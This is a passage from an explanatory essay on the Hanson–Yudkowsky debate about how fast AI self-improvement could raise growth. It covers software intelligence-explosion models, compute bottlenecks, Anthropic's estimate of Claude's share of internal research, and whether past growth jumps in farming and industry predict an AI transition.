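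This does not quite follow. Engineers might find the early stages vastly easier than evolution did and the later stages only slightly easier. Their progress would then slow sharply, even though they stayed ahead of evolution throughout. Yudkowsky recognized this possibility but thought it unlikely, because nobody has evidence for that particular pattern.

But AI has not gained abilities in the order that evolution produced them. Computers beat the best human chess players without first becoming as capable as a mouse, and today's language models learn from human writing, which no early hominid could do. These models may have easily acquired much of what evolution took millions of years to produce. If so, the hominid record is a poor guide to how hard further improvements will be.

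There is also a selection effect, because if intelligence almost never evolves, observers exist only on the few planets where it did. Yudkowsky compares this to many burglars who each have five hours to open five locks, some of which take ten hours on average and others a hundred. For the few who succeed by luck, the hundred-hour lock typically takes no longer than the ten-hour one, so we can't tell from their times which was harder.

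Similarly, a step that looks easy in our own history might be extremely hard. But such steps should be spread over the billions of years of life's history, so one is unlikely to fall in the few million years between *Australopithecus* and modern humans. Yudkowsky relies most on evidence from this period, and the possibility of hard steps does little to weaken that evidence. The argument doesn't show how hard it was for *Australopithecus* to evolve.

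Hanson interprets the same evidence differently. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he thinks language and culture came from several modest improvements to the brain rather than a clearly different architecture. He expects intelligence to consist of many tools, most of them useful for only some tasks. In a 2010 post he compared a mind to a city, which works well because countless details fit together. He saw no more reason to expect a sudden leap from a new theory of minds than to expect a brilliant theory of cities to make one city suddenly far better than all others.

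If he is right, an AI would have to improve many parts one by one, and *k* might never be far above 1. However, several modest changes to the brain did have an enormous effect, as Yudkowsky would predict. Much depends on whether those changes made individuals cleverer or allowed groups to accumulate knowledge. Groups can start to accumulate knowledge only once, and AI systems trained on human writing already benefit from the knowledge people have accumulated.

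### From brains to software

Yudkowsky's equations also have a weakness unrelated to evolution. He reasoned that if roughly constant brains had produced exponential progress, improving brains should produce something faster. But far more people do research now than a century ago, and they have far better equipment. If progress was exponential only because research effort also grew exponentially, a fixed group of researchers would have achieved much less. In a postscript to *Recursive Self-Improvement*, Yudkowsky admitted he had been too quick to call the growth of knowledge exponential.

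More recent work, such as *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025), avoids this problem by comparing progress directly with effort. Eth and Davidson consider a case where AI systems do all the research on AI software and the amount of hardware stays the same. Each time software efficiency doubles, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers. The key number, *r*, is how many times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once.

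Let *R* be this total effort and *S* the efficiency of the software. Then

*S* = *R*^*r* and d*R*/d*t* = *c* · *S*

where *c* is a constant. The second equation closes the loop, because better software does more research. If *r* is above 1, each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the one before, and if *r* is below 1, it takes more. The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes six months.

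| *r* | Time for the second doubling | Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 17 months | about 9,000 years |
| 0.8 | 7.1 months | 12 years |
| 1 | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 5.3 months | 3.1 years |
| 3.6 | 3.6 months | 1.3 years |

As *r* rises past 1, the outcome changes gradually from a fizzle to an explosion. People would see fast progress for years at both 0.8 and 1.2, and the two paths would separate completely only later. This supports the view that Yudkowsky's keyhole is fairly wide over the first thousandfold increase.

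The value of *r* is very uncertain. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) used a range of 0.4 to 3.6, which covers every row of the table. In their model, returns also fall as software approaches its physical limits. They estimated about a 60 percent chance that full automation of software research would compress more than three years of AI progress into one, and about a 20 percent chance that it would compress more than ten.

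Computing power could be a tighter limit. AI researchers test ideas by training models, and those experiments take time and hardware however clever the researchers are. Suppose thinking and coding take 60 percent of a project's time and waiting for experiments takes the other 40 percent. If AI makes the thinking and coding instantaneous, the project goes only 2.5 times as fast.

More efficient software would also help here, because the same hardware could run more experiments. But this may not be enough if new ideas have to be tested on models close to the size of the largest ones. Whitfill and Wu (2025) studied the question in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. In their basic model, extra research labour could make up for a shortage of computing power. When they accounted for the growing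 size of the leading models, neither could make up for a shortage of the other. The same data therefore supported either conclusion, depending on how large an experiment has to be.

### How strong the loop is now

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, has begun to publish estimates of how much of its own research AI does. In September 2026, its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed publishing such figures regularly, starting with Anthropic's own. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), the company estimated that Claude led about 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. "Led" means that Claude does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led or collaborated on more than 90 percent of the work but did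 none of it entirely on its own.

The estimate is based on about 15,000 tasks that Anthropic sampled from its internal records for July. Claude investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how automated the work was, so Anthropic relied on its own product to judge how much that product contributes.

The figure rose sharply over six months, but it measures how much of the loop AI has taken over, not how much each round adds to the next, so even 100 percent would leave *r* unknown. If the 26 percent took no time and everything else went on as before, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. The real effect could be larger, since Claude also helps with most of the rest, or smaller, since people need time to supervise it.

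An average success rate on separate tasks can also overstate how well AI agents would do on long projects. Suppose agents could finish half of all research tasks without help. If a project needed five such tasks in a row and failures were independent, the agents would finish it unaided only about 3 percent of the time, unless they could notice their mistakes and try again. A loop that depends on people to correct it can still speed up research, but it can't run much faster than those people work.

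## How the unit of measurement changes the size of a transition

Hanson's unit, output, is easier to work with than Yudkowsky's, optimization power, because economists can estimate output, add it up and plot it against time. Optimization power is closer to what Yudkowsky thinks drives change, but nobody has a historical data series for it.

The choice matters because a transition can be enormous in one unit and small in the other.

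### Farming in both units

In the CES fit that Hanson prefers, the doubling time of world product fell from 224,000 years under hunting to 909 under farming. Growth therefore became about 250 times as fast, the largest jump in his series.

Yudkowsky sees mostly more people doing the same kind of thinking. In a June 2008 comment, he suspected that farmers, who ate worse than hunters, may even have thought slightly worse. In *Hard Takeoff* he added that having more brains is very different from having bigger ones. A human skull holds about four times as much as a chimpanzee's, but four chimpanzees can't do the work of one human. He also doubted that a thousand scientists talking to each other could match one mind that had read everything in their field.

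How much faster would a hundred times as many people search? Yudkowsky had guessed that natural selection speeds up only with the logarithm of population size. He meant this for one kind of evolution, so applying it to human thought is only an illustration. If farming raised the population from 5 million to 500 million, the rule gives

ln(500,000,000) / ln(5,000,000) ≈ 20.0 / 15.4 ≈ 1.3

A hundredfold rise in population would make the search only 30 percent faster.

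The rule suits a search in which everyone works on the same problem. Suppose an inventor tries 1,000 designs at random and keeps the best, which amounts to about 10 bits of optimization. If a hundred inventors do this for the same problem, they try 100,000 designs, and keeping the best amounts to about 17 bits. If they work on a hundred unrelated problems instead, they get about 10 bits on each, or 1,000 bits in total.

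Farming could therefore have increased search about 1.3-fold or about a hundredfold, depending on how often people duplicated each other's work. Farmers in thousands of scattered villages probably solved many of the same problems. But farming also supported specialists, whom Yudkowsky considered even more important than the number of brains.

| Measure | Effect of farming |
|---|---|
| Growth rate of world product | About 250 times as fast |
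| Number of people | About 100 times as many |
| Speed of search, if nobody duplicates anyone's work | About 100 times as fast |
| Speed of search, by the logarithmic rule | About 1.3 times as fast |
| Design of the human brain | Roughly unchanged |

The logarithmic rule also changes which periods stand out. By Hanson's figures, the population grew from 10,000 to 4 million during the hunting era. Under the rule, this growth made search about 1.6 times as fast, which is a larger change than farming brought. Yet Hanson's series has no transition in that period.

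Both sets of figures could be right. Farming might have made growth 250 times as fast with little improvement in search if it made many easy improvements possible, such as better seeds and tamer animals. In *Observing Optimization*, a November 2008 post in his collection with Hanson, Yudkowsky made the general point that a list of growth modes doesn't show whether an innovation affected the search that led to later ones. That is true, but it also supports Hanson, because if growth can rise 250-fold while search barely changes, the speed of search predicts growth poorly.

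### Where output misleads

Yudkowsky wrote that post because Hanson had tried to test Yudkowsky's theory. Hanson reasoned that if changes in the search process matter most, growth should have sped up far more with the first humans than with farming or industry. But in Hanson's series, the three jumps are about equally large. Yudkowsky replied that a better design doesn't always lead to more of anything.

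His example is a new kind of wolf that uses 10 percent more energy a day but hunts 20 percent better. The new wolves replace the old ones. But if the supply of prey is fixed, food that supported 1,000 old wolves will support only about 909 new ones, so the population shrinks even though the design has improved.

Better weapons might also reduce the population that a region can sustain. Yudkowsky thought it more likely that they have no lasting effect, since fewer people means more food for each survivor, so the population recovers. He also recalled a remark by the investor Warren Buffett or his partner Charles Munger that a company in a fiercely competitive industry may spend millions on cutting its costs and earn little from it, because its customers get all the benefit. This example is weaker, because price-adjusted output includes what customers gain from cheaper goods.

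*The First World Takeover* gives the most extreme case. Suppose the earliest replicators have grown to a few tons of material, and someone replaces all of it with a few dozen modern cells. The mass of life falls almost to nothing, but in Yudkowsky's view the search has advanced by billions of years. He expected the mass to recover in "a handful of easy doublings". A bacterium weighs about a trillionth of a gram, so it would take more like 56 doublings, but at one a day that is still only two months.

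The example shows that the level of output can be a poor guide to what happens next. But Hanson's series tracks growth rates, which would change dramatically after the swap. The wolves are a better counterexample, because the improvement would not show up in either the size of their population or its long-run growth.

Hanson can reasonably defend his measure for the long period when extra output mostly fed extra people, because population size then reflected what people could do. The defence works better for crops than for weapons, and it works badly for ideas that took centuries to affect production. Yudkowsky's objection is strongest for those ideas. He accepts that knowledge eventually gives people more power over the world, but counting only people or grain may miss a long period of progress before that.

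### What counts as progress

Before the 1960s, many biologists took for granted that life advances over time and that humans are at the top. George Williams questioned this in his 1966 book *Adaptation and Natural Selection*, and Yudkowsky used Williams's arguments to ask what Hanson meant by a growth rate of "capability".

Complexity is hard to measure. A frog's genes have to build both a tadpole and a frog, which might make it more advanced than a mammal. By that standard the liver fluke, supposedly a simple parasite, is more advanced still. It swims to a snail, burrows in and passes through several more forms. One of these has a tail, swims to a blade of grass and lies dormant there until a sheep eats it and it can mature. Newer species are also not always better competitors. Williams noted that fishery biologists feared archaic fish such as lampreys, garpikes and bowfins because they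 competed so well.

Yudkowsky also recalled a dispute about the Cambrian explosion, when the major groups of animals separated more than 500 million years ago. One side called it a burst of creativity and wondered why evolution had since slowed down. The other answered that the differences between the groups were small at the time and look important now only because of what those animals' descendants became.

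These doubts apply to Yudkowsky's unit as much as to Hanson's. Bits of optimization depend on a ranking of designs, and for natural selection the ranking depends on the environment. If the climate cools, thick coats rank higher and thin ones lower. A species can therefore keep adapting for millions of years without steadily accumulating bits of optimization.

Yudkowsky measures evolution by how fast new adaptations replace old ones and how much genetic information a species can maintain. Neither measure has an obvious equivalent for farmers or programmers, so a series that ran from the first replicator to AI would have to change units along the way. The general definition of optimization power was also unfinished. *Mathematical measures of optimization power*, a LessWrong post, calls Yudkowsky's description informal and looks for a mathematical version.

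### How much evidence a theory needs

When Hanson demanded data, Yudkowsky answered that coarse questions need only a coarse fit. He was right in principle. You don't need a thermometer to know that a boiling kettle is hotter than an ice cube, though you would need one to compare two kettles. But he also thought it was easy to tell whether self-improvement would fall within the narrow range that allows a gradual takeoff, and nobody had the measurements to answer that.

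Hanson set a stricter standard in *Test Near, Apply Far*, another post in the Hanson and Yudkowsky collection. He argued that it is easy to invent a concept that seems to explain something distant, so people should first check whether it is useful for things they know well. If a physicist proposed a new kind of matter to explain the voids in the universe, Hanson would want to know where to find or make some nearby.

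Yudkowsky asked which concepts anyone could have tested in advance to predict human intelligence. Hanson conceded that some observers might not have had enough evidence to find good concepts. He also had trouble meeting his own standard. He offered his 1998 model of growth with machine intelligence as a promising use of standard economics, but Yudkowsky pointed out that it made machine workers cheaper and left out the effects of their thinking faster than people. Hanson answered that economists normally start with a single quantity of labour, which combines the number of workers with their hours, speed and training.

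As with farming, having a hundred times as many people may not be equivalent to having people who think a hundred times as fast. Yudkowsky said software managers know that a hundred times as many programmers achieve far less than the original team would in a hundred times as many years. If computers became a hundred times as fast, a team of machine researchers could choose whichever worked best, adding members or thinking faster. The gain should therefore be at least as large as that from giving the original team a hundred times as long. Hanson agreed that a model could reasonably treat the speed of researchers separately.

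Yudkowsky's argument assumes that nothing else, such as slow experiments, holds the researchers back. It is still a good example of what his approach can do without a historical series, because it shows that a simple count of workers leaves out something important. But we can't use it to estimate how fast an economy with such researchers would grow, so Hanson's demand for data on that question is fair.

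### The changes of unit in Hanson's series

Hanson's series mixes units. Its oldest mode is growth in the size of the largest animal brain, which Hanson says "isn't directly comparable" with the others. World product is a total for everyone alive, while the largest brain belongs to a single species. Hanson included brains because an economy of human-like creatures apparently couldn't begin until there was a land animal with hands and a human-sized brain. Brain size is a measure of the thinker instead of the product, which is closer to Yudkowsky's way of thinking.

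Hanson has not treated this mode consistently. In the April 2000 abstract he posted to a mailing list, he includes it only if "we count" the growth of animal brains. In the later post on Overcoming Bias, he starts the series with primates and calls the data on animals, foragers and early farmers "pretty poor". The table shows how the forecasts in the May 2000 paper change if we leave brains out.

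| Forecast | With brain growth | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Next doubling time, CES | 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks | 1.3 or 2.3 weeks |
| Next doubling time, sum of four | 0.05, 0.1, 1 or 4 years | 0.05, 1 or 4 years |
| Date, sum of four | 1963, 2032, 2066 or 2162 | 1963, 2032 or 2066 |
| Date, CES, growth due to each mode | 1976, 1996 or 2072 | 1976 or 1996 |
| Date, CES, doublings while dominant | 2067, 2075 or 2120 | 2067 or 2075 |

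If brains are left out, the range of speeds stays the same, although the CES forecast rests on only two past jumps. The dates change more. On one way of counting, the only dates left had already passed when Hanson wrote the paper. His 2008 forecast of about 2075 would also disappear, because industry had already lasted for more doublings than hunting or farming, and the next transition would have been overdue.

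The dates also depend on which feature of animals Hanson chose to measure. Brain size relative to body size doubled every 50 million years rather than every 34 million, which gives 11 doublings since animals became common instead of 16. This moves the forecast from 2072 to roughly 2020. The corresponding doubling time changes much less, from 2.1 weeks to about 1.5.

The unit changes again with industry. Hanson expresses world product as an equivalent number of people living at subsistence, which for early times is close to a simple head count. In the last two centuries, however, output per person has also risen steeply. If Hanson had counted only people throughout, the transition to industry would look much smaller. The population grew from 900 million in 1800 to about 6 billion in 2000, doubling every 73 years. The doubling time in the farming era was 909 years, so this is a 12-fold speed-up.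 For output, the speed-up is about 60-fold at the recent pace of growth and 144-fold on the CES fit.

Hanson had good reason to measure output rather than a head count for this period. But the similar size of his jumps depends partly on what he chose to measure in each era, and that similarity makes the next jump look predictable.

### Which graph to draw

Hanson plots output against time. The alternative from *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*, improvement against search power, can lead to a very different forecast.

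Suppose the performance of computer chips doubles every two years, while the total research effort spent on them doubles every four. Performance then quadruples each time total effort doubles. Now suppose AI systems join the research, and total effort starts to double every six months. If the relationship between performance and effort stays the same, performance will double every three months. Extrapolating from the earlier trend over time would have predicted growth only an eighth as fast.

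This example assumes that effort drives performance. In *Underconstrained Abstractions*, Yudkowsky pointed out that the history of Moore's law fits several explanations. Computing power might simply rise with time. It might depend on investment that grows even faster but brings diminishing returns, or on the work of researchers who think at a certain speed. As long as time, money and research all increase together, it is hard to tell from the record which explanation is right.

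Extrapolating from a graph plotted against time is therefore risky when the researchers are about to change. But nobody knows how to measure either axis of the alternative graph over the long run. For human evolution, Yudkowsky used time as a proxy for the input, although he accepted that selection for intelligence had probably grown stronger.

The graph works better with a more ordinary unit than bits. Eth and Davidson's *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles, is the slope of such a graph on logarithmic scales. Researchers can estimate *r*, if only roughly, without ranking every possible program. These estimates bear more directly on how fast a self-improving AI would progress, though we can't use them to determine how large a transition farming was.

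## Which past events belong in one class with advanced AI

Hanson can extrapolate from farming and industry only if AI resembles them in whatever made growth jump. Yudkowsky doubts that it does, because he thinks the important question is whether the search process itself changes. Hanson tested this view against past events on the day Yudkowsky published it.

### Hanson's test

Hanson's post *Eliezer's Meta-Level Determinism* treats Yudkowsky's story as a ranking of innovations. The largest are new optimization processes: natural selection, human brains with culture, and an AI that can redesign itself completely. Next are changes to how such a process works (cells and sex for natural selection, writing and science for humans). Other inventions come last and matter mainly when they make more inventions possible. If this ranking is right, growth should have sped up most with the start of life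 and the first human culture, much less with cells, sex, writing and science, and less still at any other time.

Hanson first compared the ranking with a list of the main events in the fossil record. The right-hand column gives Yudkowsky's view of each event, from his later posts.

| First appearance | Billion years ago | Yudkowsky's view |
|---|---|---|
| Cells | 3.8 | Borderline change to the search process |
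| Simple cells that grow in threads | 3.5 | Unimportant |
| Complex single cells | 1.8 | Unimportant |
| Complex cells with sex (uncertain) | 1.1 | Clear change to the search process |
| Animals with many cells | 0.6 | Many new designs, but the same search process |

Hanson counted perhaps two of the five events as changes to how natural selection works, and none as a new optimization process. He added that the arrival of human culture is far less noticeable in the fossil record than any of them. The record is poor, so he concluded only that it does not strongly support the ranking.

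Even that criticism is a little harsh. The first self-copying molecules left no fossils, so early cells are about the earliest sign of natural selection anyone could hope to find. The list also records new kinds of organism, not how fast anything grew. The gaps between the events are 300 million, 1.7 billion, 700 million and 500 million years, and only the last gap comes after sexual reproduction evolved.

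Readers also objected to Hanson's claims about human culture. One pointed out that North America's large animals disappeared around when people arrived. Another noted that nobody has found pottery or a large particle collider in older rocks.

Hanson's second comparison is stronger. On the curve he prefers, growth became about 150 times as fast with humans, 250 times as fast with farming and 140 times as fast with industry. He reads Yudkowsky as implying that the jump with humans should have been by far the largest.

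Hanson also assumed that Yudkowsky thought writing caused the farming transition and scientific thinking caused industry. But in a comment in the collection by Hanson and Yudkowsky, Yudkowsky described farming as coming before writing and leading to it. People who could already talk and plan noticed that sown seeds grow, and they told their friends and children. Once farmers grew more than they needed, tax collectors took the surplus. This paid for governments, cities and specialised trades, and people in the cities invented writing. On this account, farming affected the search process mainly through later developments such as writing.

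Yudkowsky had written that after a change on the meta level "everything proceeds faster from there". In response to this defence, Hanson asked why anyone should worry that a future meta-level change will cause a speed-up if past speed-ups had other causes.

Yudkowsky replied five months later that changes to the search process are so rare that most of the historical record consists of one discovery opening the way to others, sometimes with huge effects. Such changes are rare because evolution can't favour a gene for its distant benefits. Yudkowsky thought human societies also invest too little in better ways of making discoveries, because the benefits are slow, uncertain and shared with everyone. These changes could therefore be powerful despite being rare. He summed up his argument as "just imagine what's going to happen when we add recursion".

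This explains why the test came out as it did, but it leaves Yudkowsky with less evidence. If changes to the search process are too rare to produce a pattern, we can't use a pattern to show that they are powerful. He is left with natural selection, the human mind and his causal argument about feedback.

A commenter on *[SEQ RERUN] Eliezer’s Meta-Level Determinism*, a later discussion thread about Hanson's post, offered a different defence, that deeper changes should take longer to show up. Suppose one invention raises output by 10 percent at once. Another improves how people invent, so the yearly growth rate rises by 0.01 percentage points every year. After ten years the second has added only 0.5 percent to output, and it takes about 44 years to overtake the first. After a century it has added about 65 percent. A historian looking for a sudden change in growth when the second invention appeared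 would find none.

That could explain why science came well before industrial growth. But if the delay can have any length, almost any speed-up can be matched to some earlier change to the search process, so Hanson's test can no longer fail.

By the end of the exchange, the two were close to agreement on this point. Hanson proposed that they agree that an innovation's effect depends on much more than whether it is "meta". He wrote that meta-level changes may well be larger on average, but that it also matters how many new possibilities an innovation opens up. This was a small concession, since he had said in June that such changes are probably stronger if all else is equal. He had also cautioned that an AI able to change its own design may not have the wisdom to change it usefully, and Yudkowsky's replies did not remove this reason for caution.

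### What caused farming and industry

If we knew why growth sped up in the past, we could ask whether AI would speed it up in the same way. Hanson acknowledged that people have long disputed the causes and that his own explanations were partly guesses.

He thinks farming arose because people gradually accumulated skills in managing plants and animals, until they knew enough to live off the land near one place instead of constantly moving. He finds it implausible that writing caused this, because few people could write and what they wrote did little for farming.

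The dates support him. People in the Middle East farmed for more than 5,000 years before anyone there invented writing, and the Inca ran a farming empire with knotted cords instead of a script. But gradually accumulating skill doesn't easily explain why farming began independently in several parts of the world within a few thousand years of the end of the last ice age. A warmer and steadier climate is an obvious candidate for the trigger, but it can't be the whole explanation, since there is no sign that anyone farmed in the previous warm period, about 125,000 years ago. People may have needed both the climate and the accumulated knowledge.

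Hanson forecasts when the next transition will come by assuming that a growth mode ends after roughly a certain number of doublings. If hunters were ready to farm long before the climate allowed it, the length of the hunting era partly reflects the climate and is no reason to expect the industrial era to last for a similar number of doublings.

Hanson rejected scientific thinking as the main cause of the transition to industry because it had appeared in many times and places without being particularly useful. He guessed that the key was networks of "science-like specialists", which became possible only when the economy was large and dense enough. He still held this view eight years later. According to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Robin Hanson, April 20, 2016* (2016), he considered new systems of communication between experts, such as scientific societies, more important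 than any particular invention, including the steam engine.

Economic historians disagree about what caused the Industrial Revolution. Robert Allen argues that British wages were high and coal was cheap, so it paid to invent machines that used coal to save labour. Joel Mokyr puts more weight on the growth of useful knowledge and on contact between scientists and craftsmen, which is close to Hanson's guess. Both explanations could be right. Allen's explains well why the first machines appeared in Britain, but growth continued for two centuries and spread to countries with little coal, so it must also have had a lasting source of new ideas.

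Hanson's explanation of industry fits Yudkowsky's scheme well. A scientific society changes how people find things out, rather than making cloth or iron itself, and this is what Yudkowsky means by a change on the meta level. The same is true of human culture. Joseph Henrich's *The Secret of Our Success*, mentioned in Open Philanthropy's notes, argues that humans came to dominate more because they could pass on knowledge through culture than because of their small genetic differences from other primates. If both explanations are right, two of Hanson's three latest transitions began with changes in how people search and share what they find.

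Even farming may be less of an exception than it looks. Hanson later explained that by "farming" he meant whatever sped up growth at about that time. He thought specialised trades were a more promising main cause than writing, though he still found it hard to see how they could have had that effect.

The test is therefore weaker evidence against Yudkowsky's view than Hanson suggested. It counts against the ranking, under which humans should have brought a much larger jump than industry did, but it doesn't show that growth speeds up for reasons unrelated to the search process.

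### The dispute over similarity

Yudkowsky had called Hanson's comparison a surface analogy. Hanson replied in *Abstraction, Not Analogy* (November 2008) that no feature is on the surface or deep in itself, and used a hammer as an example. To calculate how hard it hits, you need its length, the mass of its head and how much energy it loses in the recoil. To decide whether to hold it up in a thunderstorm, you need to know only that it is long and conducts electricity. A mask with the same colours and texture is no help in judging the effort of carrying the hammer, but it is a good comparison if you want to hang the hammer on a wall.

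Any description that groups past events into one class leaves out most of their details, and Hanson calls such a description an abstraction. The best abstraction depends on the question. For the arrival of machine minds, he chose the abstractions economists use to study innovation and growth. In those terms, he found the arrivals of humans, farming and industry relevantly similar.

He later described the similarity more precisely. Yudkowsky's scenario involves a largely self-contained system whose abilities depend mainly on what it knows, and whose growth suddenly speeds up because a new feedback channel opens. Thousands of researchers had spent decades checking which concepts help explain such systems. In a comment on Yudkowsky's post *Surface Analogies and Deep Causes*, he added that a similarity that looks superficial to one person can be a similarity of causes to someone who knows the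 right abstractions.

Yudkowsky replied the next day in the post *Whence Your Abstractions?*, which is also in the collection by Hanson and Yudkowsky. He distinguished two ways to predict that hemlock will kill Socrates. The first is to observe that everyone who drank it before has died. The second is to reason that coniine, a chemical in hemlock, stops nerves from controlling muscles, and that Socrates has the kind of nerves and muscles it affects. The second way would work even if nobody had ever drunk hemlock.

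Yudkowsky thought that in Hanson's own examples, people find the relevant features by thinking about causes. Hanson had written that the difficulty of carrying a hammer depends on its volume and mass. But a ten-foot pin has little of either and is still awkward to carry. People see this when they imagine putting the pin into a toolbox, and they then add shape to the list. Yudkowsky noted that none of the examples involves predicting something about the hammer by grouping it with other objects, which is how Hanson makes predictions about AI.

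Yudkowsky objected to using a single word for brains, farming, industry and AI. He thought that putting things in one category amounts to predicting that they will behave alike, and he and Hanson disagreed about whether these would. He asked whether Hanson really wanted to base his category on "things that do sudden growth speedups". Hanson answered that his abstractions came from research on growth and that his cases were "not just some arbitrary list of prior events".

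Hanson's reply is fair but incomplete. Growth economics is far better supported than the measurement of optimization power, and in 2016 he still considered it the best tool available, though imperfect. But economists tested their models mostly on industrial economies, where people did all the research, so those tests can't show that the models hold when machines do it.

Defining the category by its results also creates a problem. Farming is on Hanson's list because growth sped up. AI belongs there only if growth speeds up again, so we can't use the list to predict whether it will. At best, we can use it to estimate how large the next jump will be if there is one.

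Hanson's post about the imaginary company UberTool suggests a broader category, sets of tools in which people use each tool to improve the others. Such sets are common, and their bursts of improvement usually run out quickly. By his count, no more than three in human history changed the growth rate of the world economy. If we knew only that AI was such a set, we should expect its improvement to run out quickly too. But Hanson expects more from AI because he thinks machines able to do most mental work would relieve a shortage that affects every industry.

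Yudkowsky was willing to compare self-improving AI with only one past event, the dawn of life, and he meant the comparison to convey how large the change would be, not to support an extrapolation. Nobody could have predicted life from similar events, because there were none. In principle, though, somebody could have predicted it from the behavior of atoms, which did not change, by noticing that some patterns of atoms would make more patterns like themselves.

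This is a good account of how to predict something new, but it applies only when the behaviour of the parts is already known. Yudkowsky did not say that he would have foreseen what the first replicator would lead to. Forecasting AI is even harder, since nobody has studied the parts of a future AI as thoroughly as chemists have studied atoms.

### When the cause of a trend changes

Yudkowsky distrusted growth curves because he thought people should be careful about extending a trend past a change in whatever produced it, a rule he gave in *The Weak Inside View*, another post from November 2008. He would not have objected to someone in 2008 extending Moore's law to 2015, because the same kind of engineers would still be doing the work. Even that kind of extrapolation could fail, as it did when house prices fell after a long rise without any great change in how the housing market worked. But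 he thought extending Moore's law past the point where machines replace the engineers was a much greater mistake.

Yudkowsky recounts in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil had a chart showing when $1,000 would buy a computer as powerful as a human brain, then one a thousand times as powerful, and then one a billion times as powerful. All three points lay on the same trend. In 2001, Yudkowsky asked him whether minds that powerful would speed the trend up, and Kurzweil replied that they were what would keep it going. Yudkowsky cautions that Kurzweil answered on the spot and may since have changed his mind.

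To test the answer, Yudkowsky imagines researchers who think a million times as fast as people. He considers this physically possible, because nerve cells fire at most about 200 times a second and their signals travel at less than a millionth of the speed of light. Such researchers would do a year of thinking in about 31 seconds, and as much thinking as would fit between the birth of Socrates and the death of Alan Turing in about 21 hours.

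Suppose computing power doubles every 18 months while humans do the research. Machine researchers who think a million times faster could do 18 months of thinking in 47 seconds. If the next doubling still took them 18 months, they would have spent one and a half million years of thought on it. For that to happen, the problem would have to become vastly harder at exactly the moment machines took over the research, and Yudkowsky sees no reason for such a coincidence.

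He seems right about the direction of the change, but not necessarily about its size. Better chips also require experiments and factories, and waiting for these would limit the gain, as it does in AI research. We can't tell from the trend over time how much of the 18 months is spent waiting, so we can't use it to predict how much faster chips would improve.

Better computing has not always shortened the doubling time either. Engineers have long used each generation of chips to help design the next. Intel's spending and research hours also grew exponentially, though more slowly than the power of its chips, as Carl Shulman pointed out. Better tools and more researchers kept progress roughly on trend as the problems became harder. Some of the gain from faster researchers would also go toward offsetting this growing difficulty.

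Robert Lucas published a well-known economic version of Yudkowsky's rule in 1976. For years, unemployment in the United States had seemed to be lower when inflation was higher, a relationship called the Phillips curve. This suggested that the central bank could raise employment by allowing prices to rise faster. Suppose workers expect prices to rise by 2 percent and accept a 3 percent pay rise. If prices then rise by 6 percent, labour has become cheaper and firms hire more people. But workers soon learn to expect 6 percent inflation and ask for a 7 percent pay rise, so the extra jobs disappear while inflation stays high.

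The relationship had held only while people expected the central bank to restrain inflation, and it shifted when policy changed. Lucas concluded that to predict the effects of a new policy, economists need a model of what stays the same when the policy changes, such as people's preferences and the available technology. Yudkowsky asks for an equivalent model of AI, one that describes how progress depends on the speed, size and design of the minds that produce it, so that it still holds when those minds improve.

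The critique works well against Kurzweil's chart, but Hanson makes a different extrapolation. He expects the industrial growth rate to jump when machine intelligence arrives, and he extrapolates only the size of the jump. On his account, the earlier jumps also had different causes but were still similar in size. So he can reply that his cases already involve changes of cause, and that nobody has shown why the next one should be different.

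Yudkowsky answers that the human brain stayed the same through farming and industry. Only Hanson's first jump, from animals to humans, involved a new kind of mind, and it sped up growth about 150-fold, which is less than the jump to farming and only slightly more than the jump to industry. This is Hanson's best evidence if the figure is taken at face value, but the figure compares the growth of animal brains with the growth of the human population, and a different unit gives a very different result.

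In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky calculates that a mutation with a 3 percent advantage needs 768 generations to spread through a population of 100,000. At 25 years per generation, that is about 19,000 years. A programmer can make a useful change to a design in a day, which is about seven million times as fast. This overstates the programmer's advantage, because many mutations can spread at once. Even so, the arrival of human intelligence, the only past case of a new kind of mind, is a very large change by Yudkowsky's measure, while in Hanson's series of growth modes it is an ordinary transition.

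Yudkowsky also thought that Hanson's estimates would be too low, because his model of machine intelligence left out faster thinking and larger, better-designed minds, all of which should raise growth. Hanson replied that every model has to leave out important factors, and that he didn't consider these negligible. Yudkowsky agreed in general but maintained that the omissions here all lower the estimate. That is true of the ones he lists, but slow experiments and tasks that only people can do would reduce growth.

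### What three or four cases can support

Even if Hanson's cases belong together, there are very few of them. We can gauge how much they support by measuring each jump as the number of times the doubling time halved, and assuming the jumps are random draws from the same bell-shaped distribution. A standard formula then gives the range that should contain the next jump 95 percent of the time. The doubling times come from Hanson's preferred curve.

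| Jumps included | Next growth rate, compared with the industrial rate | Next doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humans, farming and industry | 40 to 760 times as fast | 3 days to 8 weeks |
| Farming and industry only | Half as fast to 68,000 times as fast | 50 minutes to 12 years |

The forecast is wide but still informative when it is based on three jumps, and almost useless when it is based on two, because two are too few to estimate well how much such jumps vary. Its precision therefore depends on the jump from animals to humans, which Hanson considers the most speculative. Even the wider range is too narrow, because the calculation treats the past doubling times as exact.

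Hanson based his magazine forecast on only the last two jumps. Foresight Institute's *Singularity part 2* calls the resulting range of 60 to 250 times "a bit hard to swallow", arguing that growth modes "don't descend from above".

In *All of Brian Holtz's Comments + Replies*, Holtz makes a more basic objection to a similar forecast by the researcher Ege Erdil. He argues that two transitions in all of human history don't establish a series, and that calling them "phase shifts" makes it sound as if some law required more. Erdil replied that nobody can assume present growth will continue forever either. He said that any forecast requires some model, and that his was meant to provide an outside view of how often such transitions happen. His reply is a good reason to include Hanson's series among the possibilities, but not to rely on it alone.

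Hanson thought there was a chance of between a quarter and a half that the pattern of past growth modes would not continue. He told Yudkowsky that a break in the pattern would be "only one or two bits of surprise", about as surprising as a coin landing heads once, or twice in a row.

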